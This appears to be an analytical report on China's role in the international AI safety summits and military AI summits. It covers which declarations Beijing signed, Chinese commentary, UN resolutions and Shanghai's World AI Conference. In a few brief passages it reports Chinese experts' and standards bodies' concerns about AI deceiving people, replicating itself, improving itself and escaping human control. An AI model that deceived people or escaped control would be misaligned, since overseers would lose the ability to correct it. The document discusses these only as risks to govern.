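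Readers of Chinese texts normally see only the final wording, but an apparent editing mistake shows how much it can change before publication. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, published *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* in July. The Chinese edition contains two versions of a paragraph about American policy. In one, the United States and its allies are forming a "de-Sinicised" technology circle and blockading China. The other replaces "blockade" with "management" and "de-Sinicised" with "self-reliant", and no longer names China as the target. Most likely somebody toned the paragraph down and forgot to delete the original.

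### What the ministries say

On 2 November 2023, while ministers were meeting at Bletchley Park, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin took questions in Beijing on Gaza, Myanmar and waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Neither he nor the reporters mentioned the summit, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on November 2, 2023* (2023).

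The science ministry published Wu Zhaohui's speech. MERICS's *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit* noted that Chinese ministries were starting to compete over AI diplomacy, and that the science ministry has no role in testing or certifying models. MERICS cited this competition as one reason to doubt that practical cooperation would follow.

Chinese officials soon went back to publicising their own plan. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023) presents his 11 November article in The Times as China's vision of AI governance, built around Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. On 24 November officials held a press conference about the Initiative for foreign media. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* (2023) reports that an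 industry ministry official there said he hoped China and the United States would cooperate more on AI technology.

The foreign ministry said much more about Paris. At its briefing on 12 February 2025, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, for more information about the summit, and he answered with what looks like a prepared statement. Much of it was about how the summit had treated China. The ministry quotes him as saying that participants praised China's progress in AI and its principles for governing the technology.

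Guo did not mention any particular danger from AI. When a reporter from the French agency AFP raised JD Vance's charge that authoritarian regimes used AI to control their citizens, Guo replied that China takes "the safety and security of AI seriously" but did not address the point about control.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry made no such statement about the New Delhi summit at its briefings on either side of the Lunar New Year holiday. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2026* (2026), from four days before the summit opened, does not mention it. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026), from three days after India published the declaration, does not mention it either, although reporters did ask about AI. Reuters asked whether DeepSeek had trained a model on banned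 Nvidia chips, and AFP asked about the American company Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had illegally extracted capabilities from its chatbot. Mao said she was not familiar with either matter.

This silence is weak evidence that Beijing thought little of the New Delhi summit. Spokespeople mostly answer what reporters ask, and the foreign ministry had more reason to report on Xi's special representative in Paris than on another ministry's vice minister in New Delhi. Still, CCTV could have asked about New Delhi, but on 24 February it asked about a visit by the German chancellor instead.

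The official wording also changed. In 2023 Xinhua headlined its report from Bletchley Park "China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit". Its report on Zhang's speech in Paris appeared on the Chinese government's website under a headline about China's willingness to "promote AI development with other countries". In 2026 the science ministry's account of New Delhi stressed help for the Global South, though China had demanded a greater voice for developing countries since Bletchley Park. The hosts had changed the event's name in the same direction, from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and then "AI Impact Summit", so Chinese officials may have been matching each summit's theme.

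### State media on Bletchley Park and Paris

Chinese state newspapers were more combative than the ministries. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) argued that China was too big to ignore, so Western countries tried to "entice" it into cooperating in some areas while trying to "crack down" on it in others. It called this hypocritical and predicted that it would harm those countries. To show China's importance in AI, it cited a brokerage's estimate that Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models, 40% of the world's total.

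This fairly describes British and American policy that autumn, but the policy isn't necessarily hypocritical. China also cooperates with countries it competes against.

The two Chinese experts in the article disagree about the summit. Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at a university in Nanjing, thought people would look back on the Bletchley Declaration as the origin of AI governance. He welcomed China's part in it because China could speak for the Global South and offer an alternative to Western regulation. Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, thought the "like-minded" countries were following an American strategy of forming a "small circle" against China.

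Li also claimed that China lets companies sell AI first and regulates when needed, while the EU regulates beforehand. This claim fits poorly with China's rules for public chatbots, which required developers to give the regulator access before release.

Global Times had a different emphasis in its Chinese edition. About a week after the summit, an article there (2023) discussed whether AI might turn on people, deliberately or not. Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said developers should pursue "value alignment" from the start and prevent deception and other harmful output. The article then discussed international coordination, under a heading that described the UN as the most suitable platform. This supports Logogram's view that Chinese talk of AI risk is not aimed only at foreigners.

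Other state outlets used the summits to praise China. CGTN published an opinion piece titled *China's presence glorifies the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Bosu, 2023). After Paris, China Daily Global put the American refusal to sign on its front page in *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), and Global Times led with the reply to Vance in *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025).

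### Chinese commentary on India's summit

Chinese commentators mostly saw the New Delhi summit as India's attempt to raise its standing, and doubted that Indian technology could support that ambition. When India announced its invitation to China in December 2025, Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at the AI Insight Think Tank, told Global Times that India hoped to gain more influence by bringing the two leading AI powers together and presenting itself as a neutral country between them.

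Sana Hashmi, a scholar at the Taiwan Asia Exchange Foundation, surveyed Chinese news sites and social media for ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026). One online commentator called the summit a "giant tech carnival". Others said India was seeking to become a third pole beside the United States and China. On the microblogging site Weibo, one commentator said that India had invited China right after reaching an agreement with Washington, and many saw the invitation as a sign that Narendra Modi did not want to depend on the West.

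Hashmi also quotes Lai Jiaqi, a reporter for the news site Guancha, whose explanation of India's motives is almost the same as Zhu's, including the phrase about joining the "core of global AI governance". Lai may have taken the explanation from Zhu, so the two opinions may not be independent.

Zhu pointed to India's severe shortage of computing power, made worse by American export restrictions. Chen Xiaoyang, a correspondent for the party newspaper Guangming Daily, acknowledged that foreign companies were investing heavily in Indian data centres, but said that India was short of energy and water, that its chip-making was weak and that it was hard to earn money from its many users. Chen added that India trains plenty of engineers but loses many of the best to multinational companies and foreign countries.

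Commentators disagreed about how far behind India is in AI and what this means for China. Lin Minwang, an expert on South Asia at Fudan University, placed India in the world's second or third tier. He saw openings for cooperation because India has a lot of data and many uses for AI. A writer on the blogging platform Baijiahao thought India was still far from the second tier and trailed Japan and South Korea in industry. The writer suspected India of using the summit to draw supply chains away from China.

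Hashmi found that Chinese commentators welcomed a challenge to Western dominance but did not yet see India as an equal competitor. Her survey contains very little about the dangers of AI or the text China endorsed. The commentators she quotes were interested in India's position between Washington and Beijing, and many of their doubts would apply to any country without its own advanced chips.

### A bid for Anglo-American control

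The most hostile scholarly reading came out in October 2023, before the first summit, from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government. Its report on how to build international rules for AI, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Lu Chuanying and colleagues, 2023), said that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were trying to monopolise the making of these rules.

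They argued that the British summit only appeared to be about a common approach to risk. Rishi Sunak had inadvertently revealed its real purpose, they wrote, which was to strengthen cooperation with Washington and secure "joint leadership" in future technologies. They also believed that Britain wanted an international AI regulator in London, which would give it control over the debate on rules.

The summit did not create such a regulator. But Britain did get the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and a leading part in the network of safety institutes, so Lu and colleagues were partly right about its ambitions. They also say China should put forward its own plan and seek a leading role in making the rules, so they object to who would lead at least as much as to the idea of leadership.

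They wanted China to take part in discussions of international rules, which they wrote would help it learn from advanced ideas about governance. They preferred the UN as the main forum, but also wanted China to set up dialogues on AI safety and stability with the United States and Britain to prevent misjudgements. They thought Chinese technology companies should be a main force in making international rules because these companies know the risks best. Few of those companies have since joined the summits' pledges.

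In the report, Lu and colleagues also attribute poorer countries' weakness in rule-making partly to low motivation and awareness, and tell them to wake up quickly. Chinese diplomats, who usually blame exclusion by the West, would probably not be so frank.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu Ying, CnAISDA's main advocate, took a warmer view. On 10 February 2025 she joined Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a Princeton scholar, on a panel about the science of AI safety. Fu praised Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and said it had received much attention in China. She was particularly struck by its argument that the decisions of societies and governments will determine how AI turns out.

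Fu divided Chinese concerns about AI into three levels, according to Tsinghua CISS. The first is the risk of using AI in fields such as finance and medicine. The second is the risk from more advanced systems in the future, which she said China takes seriously, citing its signature of the Bletchley Declaration. The third is geopolitics. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that humans could probably keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that machines were more likely to win if countries used AI against each other.

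Fu disagreed with Bengio about open-source models. She accepted that releasing them carries risks, but said it lets people find and fix security flaws sooner and fits a Chinese belief that technology should benefit the people. She was more worried by large companies whose models are completely opaque. Bengio feared that criminals and other bad actors would misuse open models, though he agreed that openness makes problems easier to find. The account of his concession comes from Fu's side, in the Tsinghua record and Fu (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*.

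Fu's argument works better for accidental flaws than for misuse, because a company can't recall an open model that turns out to help someone make a weapon. Her country also had a stake in the question, since, as she wrote, most Chinese companies prefer open-source development.

In Tsinghua's Chinese and English records of her remarks, she says that China pays close attention to discussions of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The South China Morning Post article, which Tsinghua CISS dates to 12 February, instead refers to the risks of "generative AI", a term that covers ordinary chatbots. This looks like an editor's mistake, but the newspaper's readers would have missed her clearest reference to the most advanced systems.

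Fu blamed Washington for "poisoning the atmosphere" with its efforts to block Chinese technology. But she argued that Chinese and foreign scientists broadly agree about safety, and she did not treat the summits as a Western club. Concordia AI had reported such agreement on frontier risks around the time of the Bletchley Park summit.

### Less safety on the agenda

Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan argued in 2026 that the Paris and New Delhi summits had turned away from AI safety towards development, innovation and investment. They saw this shift as part of a Western retreat that also included the renaming of the British and American safety institutes and a G7 statement on AI and prosperity.

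The researchers are right about the change but wrong about who was responsible. India, a non-Western country, hosted the New Delhi summit, and China endorsed both declarations. They also seem to like much of the new agenda. Elsewhere in the report, they welcome a stage of "equal emphasis on development and security", with more help for countries that lack their own AI.

They most value the scientific work that came from the earlier summits. In the Chinese edition, they write that governments have given safety a lower priority but scientists are still cooperating. They call the release of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 a landmark. Shared tests, risk frameworks and systems for reporting accidents could become what they call the "greatest common divisor", the most that rival governments can agree on. These subjects are less politically sensitive than most, so it is easier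 for governments to start with them.

The Fudan researchers use the New Delhi summit to illustrate why such work is hard. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagreed there about when AGI would arrive, with estimates ranging from two or three years to five to eight years. Without an agreed way to recognise AGI, the researchers argue, governments may regulate too late, after it has arrived unnoticed, or too early and hold back useful technology.

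Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who had introduced CnAISDA in Paris, was more worried about AI but had little interest in the summits. In July 2026 he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that loss of control was the most concerning of the main risks. He said AI systems might start to improve themselves without human engineers, and "that is a stage that must be avoided". Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, published the interview in English.

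Xue argued that China now has a duty to find the way forward, as the leading countries did in the first two industrial revolutions. When the interviewer asked whether any other country had made similar high-level declarations or taken comparable action, Xue named the UN and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, but said few countries had taken such initiatives. He did not mention the British and French summits, which would have been the obvious examples.

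The interview was mostly about Shanghai and Xi's proposals, so the omission may not mean much. The interviewer also asked what global AI governance reveals about Chinese Communists, which left little room for criticism of the party. Xue's remarks on self-improving AI are better evidence of real concern, because they go well beyond praise for China and he made them to a Chinese audience. However, Xi had also called that month for measures to prevent loss of control.

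### Disagreements over rules and Washington

Chinese scholars disagree about how strict international rules should be. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), from a school of Marxism in Chengdu, argue that most existing rules are too soft in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, an article on China's approach to AI safety. They say that governments will not follow the rules consistently without a way to enforce them, and that too many separate organisations make joint action harder.

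Liu and Xu praise the Bletchley Declaration as the first global statement on AI and a sign of China's willingness to cooperate, although no one can enforce it. They find existing organisations too scattered, but also support China's proposal for WAICO, which would add another.

Yao Xu and colleagues expect less from any agreement. They think a single strict global framework is unrealistic in the short term, and want governments to begin with dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and false information. They would set red lines for a few intolerable risks, including loss of control and AI attacks on power grids or financial systems, and leave most other uses to flexible national rules. They say both China and the United States prefer not to legislate too early. In 2023 Yao Jia had told Global Times readers that an AI law was on the Chinese government's legislative plan for that year.

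Another disagreement is about the United States. Lu and colleagues wanted a dialogue with Washington in 2023, and Fu thought in 2025 that global cooperation required the two countries to work together. Xue said in 2026 that there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present, and he thought this made Chinese leadership all the more important. The Fudan researchers recommend unofficial meetings between scholars, which can continue when governments stop talking.

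These authors argue about methods and partners, but they don't openly criticise their government's choices at the summits. Fu, Liu and Xu all cite China's signature at Bletchley Park, but none mentions that China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

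## Why China signs some declarations and not others

China endorsed the summit texts of 2023, 2025 and 2026 but not the ministers' statement issued in Seoul in May 2024. All four are voluntary, so China was not avoiding a legal duty in Seoul. It has not given its reasons, so any explanation is an inference. The best test of an explanation is whether it also fits China's decisions at the other three summits. Several reasons that sound convincing for Seoul would also have kept China from signing the Bletchley Declaration.

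### What each explanation predicts

Some explanations concern the wording of the declarations. If China avoids specific demands, it should sign general texts and decline any that call for governments to set limits on risk or arrange outside tests of their companies' models. If it objects to liberal values, it should decline the texts that emphasize them most. If it mainly wants help for poorer countries and a bigger role for the UN, it should sign the texts that emphasize those goals.

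Other explanations concern the process that produced the declaration. If they are right, China would be more willing to sign a text it helped draft, and less willing to sign when the hosts excluded it from part of the meeting.

The other possible explanations are political. China might sign when it has good relations with the host, or decide based on what the United States does. Its decision might also depend on which ministry handles the summit, since Chinese ministries compete over AI and differ in how strict they want to be.

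| Explanation | Bletchley Park: signed | Seoul: did not sign | Paris: signed | New Delhi: signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific limits and testing | Few | Thresholds and outside evaluation | None | None | Fits |
| Values language | Human rights | Human rights and "shared values" | "Human rights based" | No human rights | Fails on Paris |
| Development and the UN | Some development, little UN | Some development, little UN | Much of both | Wide access, UN not named | Cannot separate Bletchley Park from Seoul |
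| China's part in drafting | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A Chinese expert in one working group | Untestable |
| Kept out of part of the meeting | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | Fails on Bletchley Park |
| Relations with the host | Strained | Premier about to visit | Good | Improving | Fails on Bletchley Park and Seoul |
| What the United States did | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | No pattern |
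| Leading ministry | Science | Unknown | Vice premier in charge | Science | Untestable |

### What the four summits rule out

China's relations with the host country are the weakest explanation. China signed at Bletchley Park while British politicians were arguing about an alleged Chinese spy in Westminster, and did not sign the Seoul statement even though its premier was due in the city that week.

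Human rights language doesn't explain China's decision not to sign the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement either, because the Paris text went furthest on human rights and China signed it. The remaining possible objection is to the phrase "our shared values", which the Seoul statement uses in a sentence about using trustworthy AI to build "mutual trust", in a section on including poorer countries. Chinese diplomats may have disliked the phrase, but it probably isn't enough to explain the decision.

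China's interest in development and the UN helps explain why it liked the Paris text, but not why it treated the Bletchley Park and Seoul texts differently. If anything, the Seoul ministers offered more on development. They wanted to do joint research with developing countries and help those countries design their own AI. Neither the Bletchley Park text nor the Seoul one gave the UN a leading role in governing AI. The Seoul statement mentions the UN mainly through existing agreements, such as a Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

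China neither follows the United States nor consistently opposes it. The two governments made the same choice at Bletchley Park and New Delhi and opposite choices in Seoul and Paris, so they matched half the time, as one would expect by chance.

A subtler version is that China avoids texts that seem to come from an American-led bloc. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that American efforts to unite like-minded governments around "democratic values" strengthened Beijing's fear of containment. They describe Chinese AI diplomacy in general and don't apply the argument to the Seoul statement. The ministers' list also doesn't look much like a Western bloc, since it includes India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia.

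Two explanations can't be tested because the evidence is missing. Outsiders don't know what Chinese officials asked for in most of the drafts, and the public records of the ministers' meeting in Seoul do not name China's delegate or the delegate's ministry. There is one clue about the ministries. On 14 May 2024, eight days before that meeting, American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists six bodies on the Chinese side:

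- the foreign ministry;
- the science ministry;
- the industry ministry;
- the economic planning agency;
- the internet regulator;
- the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission.

With so many ministries working on the subject that month, it seems unlikely that one decided about the Seoul text without the others knowing. This is a guess based on the timing, though, and they could still have disagreed.

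### The explanations that survive

The wording on thresholds and testing fits all four summits, because only the Seoul ministers planned to work on thresholds.

Other Chinese texts support this explanation. Neither the Chinese company pledge of December 2024 nor the Chinese version of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris contains thresholds. An industry body and a group of research institutions wrote these texts, so they don't prove what the government thinks. But Qiao-Franco and van Beek recount that Chinese diplomats have also said any UN regulation should leave countries free to make their own rules, and common thresholds would reduce that freedom.

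There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The ministers' commitment was weak, and they recognised that governments would set their own frameworks for managing risk within their "respective jurisdictions". Beijing had also already supported testing. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for it, and in March 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution that covered testing and evaluation, according to Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reports that China's ambassador in London still spoke of the need for risk testing in 2025. If the content of the Seoul statement deterred China, the most likely cause is the plan for thresholds shared with other governments.

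China's exclusion from part of a summit better explains its decisions if the order of events matters, since China was excluded from part of the Bletchley Park summit and still signed the Declaration. There, governments settled the Declaration before the session that excluded China. In Seoul, the leaders met first, without China. The ministers then wrote that they were building on priorities "discussed on day 1" and wanted "actionable items to implement them". By signing the ministers' statement, China would have agreed to carry forward the work of a meeting it had not been invited to.

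The ministers' session may have strengthened that impression. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says its delegate used the safety session to present Japan's new AI safety institute and report progress on a group of countries supporting the Hiroshima process, which the G7 had started.

This explanation also has a weakness, because 17 of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement had not been in the leaders' session either. Beijing may have resented its exclusion more than Chile or New Zealand did, since it regards itself as a leading AI power, but that is an extra assumption.

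Four summits are too few to choose between these two accounts. The Seoul text was the only one with a plan for thresholds and the only one that built on a meeting without China, so both accounts make the same predictions. With so few summits, chance matches are also likely. If a coin toss decided whether each summit had some feature, there would be sixteen possible patterns, two of which would set Seoul apart from the rest. A meaningless feature would therefore have a one-in-eight chance of fitting perfectly. The table tests eight explanations, so we would expect about one to fit perfectly even if all eight were meaningless.

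If the host of a future summit admitted China to every session and the text included thresholds, a refusal to sign would suggest that China had earlier objected to the wording, while a signature would suggest that it had objected to being excluded.

### Three summits on military AI

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), provides three more cases. These summits cover military AI, which the AI summit series leaves out, and they also end in voluntary texts that governments can endorse.

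| REAIM summit | Text | Endorsing states | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first REAIM summit. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states supported the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, so China was among them. Reuters put the number at more than 60 in *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, published by the South China Morning Post.

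The Call to Action required very little of its endorsers. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes them as wanting responsible military AI "higher on the political agenda" and more initiatives to support it. Reuters called the text "modest", and human rights experts complained that it did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones. China recommended working through the UN but still signed, so its preference for the UN doesn't stop it from endorsing texts made elsewhere.

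In Seoul, 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action, according to South Korea's foreign ministry (*Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, 2024). A Chinese government delegation attended the ministerial dialogue, but China did not support the text. Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, also reported that China had changed its position since The Hague.

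Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 states in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), and neither China nor the United States is among them. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. China had endorsed the text at The Hague, although the Dawn report says it endorsed neither earlier summit's text. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that A Coruña was the first REAIM summit whose text neither power supported.

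### Why China refused the military blueprint

The Blueprint for Action was more specific than the Call to Action. Its best-known passage is a promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 2024). Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, had said that summer that every country should accept this principle. According to GZERO Media, the White House had already disclosed that China refused.

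In November 2024, two months after the summit, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which shows that the principle was acceptable to China in some form. China may have objected to the exact wording at the summit, or to accepting such a limit in a text that others had organised. It may also have wanted to save the concession for direct talks with Washington. The November agreement is consistent with all three explanations.

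Among nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. China and India did not, nor did Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

China's foreign ministry gave no reason. When reporters asked, spokeswoman Mao Ning said the delegation had "elaborated on China's principles of AI governance" and referred them to Xi's Initiative, according to Fox News (2024). The Initiative, announced after the summit in The Hague, does little to explain the decision, since it supports keeping AI under human control.

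The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives the fullest outside explanation, listing several possible motives. China may want to develop military AI as fast as the United States does. American chip controls may make it wary of any framework that could slow it further. It may also feel that it already shapes global norms through its own Initiative and the UN, and prefer those to agreements it thinks the West dominates. The foundation attributes the first motive to what "some observers suspect" and cites no Chinese official for any of them.

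The wording of the texts changed between the two summits, so it is a better candidate for explaining China's different response than concern about chips or a preference for the UN. Those can't explain the difference because both predate the first summit. Washington imposed the first version of its current chip controls in October 2022, four months before China endorsed the Call to Action. Chinese diplomats had also been promoting their own position on military AI at the UN for years. In a December 2021 paper for a review of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they argued for using AI peacefully and leaving no country behind.

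The text adopted in A Coruña was also detailed, with 20 principles covering human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and the training of operators. Governments would share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The American refusal to sign makes China's reasons harder to identify. China may have disliked the content, or seen no point in accepting limits that its main rival had rejected.

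### What the military summits add

The military summits further weaken the idea that China refused to sign because of who was hosting. China signed in The Hague, at a summit South Korea co-organised, so neither of its refusals in Seoul is likely to have been a reaction to South Korea as host. Britain co-hosted both Seoul meetings, but China had signed in Britain too.

They also show that China will decline a voluntary text even when it hasn't first been excluded from a meeting. Its delegates took part in the ministerial dialogue on military AI, and the reports mention no session that excluded them. Exclusion may still have contributed to China's absence from the ministers' statement in May, but it is no longer needed to explain that absence.

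The content of the texts fits China's decisions best. Across the seven texts in the two series, China signed the general ones and declined the three that were most specific about limits or controls. A feature unrelated to China's decisions would match that pattern by chance about one time in 64. That figure overstates the evidence, because the judgement about which texts count as specific was made with China's decisions already known. Hindsight did not affect at least one such judgement, since Reuters called the Call to Action modest in 2023, before China had declined any of the texts.

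Military texts also involve secrecy and deterrence, which matter much less in a statement on commercial models. In early February 2026, neither power endorsed the military text at A Coruña, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration about two weeks later. The military summits therefore make it more plausible, though not certain, that content explains China's decision on the ministers' statement.

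Scholars say little about that statement itself. The speculation DigiChina collected was about China's absence from the network of safety institutes, but readers can easily mistake it for an explanation of the missing signature.

### What a signature changes in Chinese policy

China's most important binding AI rules predate the declarations it signed, so its signatures can't have influenced them. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in July 2023, and CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe Chinese regulators as pragmatic, introducing new tools when a practical need arises. If the signatures did influence policy, later rules or standards should resemble the declarations China joined.

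The most plausible effect of the Bletchley Declaration is a technical document on testing generative AI, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Like the committee's October 2023 draft, it was mostly about domestic concerns, but it also mentioned "long-term risks", including deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks.

The Chinese committee can't have taken the idea of models that copy themselves from either summit text. The Bletchley Declaration did not mention such models, and ministers in Seoul mentioned them three months after the committee did. The committee more likely drew on the work of researchers in China and abroad, who were already discussing these dangers.

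The same document makes it less likely that China objected to how the Seoul ministers described the risks, because Chinese standard-setters had named two of those risks before the ministers did.

Chinese policy then moved further toward the Seoul statement, although China had not signed it. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 covers two of the dangers in the Seoul statement and recommends tracking safety incidents. In January 2025 the standards committee published a draft list of possible standards, including some on loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks.

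None of this depended on China signing a declaration. China joined the Paris declaration only in February 2025, and that text doesn't discuss loss of control. The comparison is rough, because standards take a long time to write and the Bletchley Declaration may have had a delayed effect. But the declaration China declined to sign would have been a better guide to its policy in this period than the ones it signed.

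No known Chinese rule or standard cites a summit declaration. This is weaker evidence against the summits' influence than it seems, because even an official influenced by a summit would have little reason to mention it. Chinese officials who want an authority for their work can cite Xi's Initiative instead, as the internet regulator's bureau director did in November 2023.

China's general AI law has not moved faster since Bletchley Park. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both proposed sending a draft to the legislature. Qiao-Franco and van Beek found in 2025 that more urgent economic problems had taken priority over the law.

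The summits may still influence Chinese policy through the people who attend them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that Chinese researchers, technical officials and business people share many concerns with their foreign counterparts, which helps explain why Chinese rules partly converge with those elsewhere. Such people advise regulators by writing commissioned reports and making recommendations directly to ministries. If this is the main route of influence, attending a summit matters more than signing its declaration, and China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul.

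### The case that signing is free

Sceptics can take all this as proof that China's signatures are empty signalling. In their view, China signs a voluntary text, gains some credit for cooperating, and goes on doing what it had already planned. Their best example is the Paris summit, where China took on no new work.

China declined to sign the ministers' statement in May 2024 and the military blueprint in September, even though it had sent delegations to both meetings. Officials evidently saw some disadvantage in signing. A signature gives foreign governments and journalists words to quote back at Beijing, and a voluntary text may become the starting point for a stricter one. These are plausible reasons to decline, but no Chinese official has confirmed that they mattered.

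China seems to have lost very little by declining to sign the ministers' statement. It kept its place on the panel for the International AI Safety Report, and the next two hosts still invited it. With so little pressure to sign, a minor objection to the wording or to how the hosts treated China could have been enough to make it decline.

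## The United Nations, Shanghai and direct talks with Washington

Not signing a summit document does China little harm, partly because it can pursue its aims for AI governance elsewhere. It votes in the UN General Assembly, hosts its own conference in Shanghai and holds intermittent direct talks on AI with the United States, and no summit host can exclude it from any of these.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it can decide | What China gains |
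|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states | Non-binding resolutions | Support from developing countries, which are the majority |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 independent experts; all member states | Summaries of evidence; no rules | A place that does not depend on an invitation |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | Ministers, companies and scientists whom China invites | Texts in the conference's name | Control of the agenda |
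| Talks with the United States | Leaders and officials of two countries | Alerts about incidents, exchanges on testing, military limits | Treatment as an equal, and a chance to raise chip controls |

### The General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024. In March, the United States led a resolution calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. China led the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build their capacity in AI, with the backing of over 140 countries. The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and both passed without a vote.

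Agreement was easier than it sounds because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and both texts leave out military AI. The Chinese resolution also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. Beijing can quote that language against American export controls, but the resolution cannot oblige Washington to allow chip exports.

The July resolution gave China a text of its own, whereas at the summits it has only joined declarations that other governments drafted. Chinese officials presented the resolution as a Chinese achievement in both Paris and New Delhi. In December 2024, China and Zambia also set up a "group of friends" at the UN to keep working on the subject.

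In August 2025 the General Assembly created the two bodies that the Paris signatories had promised to support, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make rules. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from one country. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel reviews the evidence each year without recommending policies. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

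The limit on nationality prevents China from dominating the panel, however many supporters it has in the Assembly. But Beijing has become more comfortable at the UN because Washington has pulled back from it. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against.

A third UN project, the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, began in Geneva on 5 July 2026. It is a network of training centres, and Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in Shanghai, is a founding member. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that Shen Jian, a Chinese diplomat at the UN, wanted "concrete and sustainable cooperation" on training and on using the technology. Xinhua's summary of his remarks does not mention any danger from AI. This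 emphasis probably appealed to most UN members, because they have no advanced models whose dangers would concern them and would like access to some.

### From trade fair to diplomatic venue

The World AI Conference (WAIC) began in 2018 mainly as an industry show, where companies displayed robots and chips. The government turned it into a diplomatic event in 2024, when it added a "high-level meeting" on global governance and Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. According to Concordia AI, nobody so senior had attended before. Li returned in 2025, and Xi spoke in 2026, five months after China sent a vice minister to New Delhi.

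The 2024 conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. It covers development and safety, and supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. It looks like a summit declaration but has no list of governments attached, so no other country took on even a voluntary commitment.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference released in July 2025, is more detailed. Concordia AI lists its proposals on safety, which include:

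- risk assessments and plans for emergencies;
- shared platforms for safety tests whose results different countries would accept;
- a global framework for sharing information about threats;
- more research on how AI systems reach their answers;
- safety guidelines for open-source developers.

The proposal on testing is the most surprising. China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, which called for common guidelines on testing, but a year later the plan from its own conference called for tests that countries would mutually recognise. Chinese companies would benefit, because a model that passed at home would not need another test abroad. Concordia AI's summary of the plan mentions no thresholds for severe risk, which fits the view that China objected more to shared thresholds than to testing in Seoul.

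The plan is weak evidence of what the government will do. It came out in the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI found no public body responsible for carrying it out.

### Safety talk in Shanghai, Paris and New Delhi

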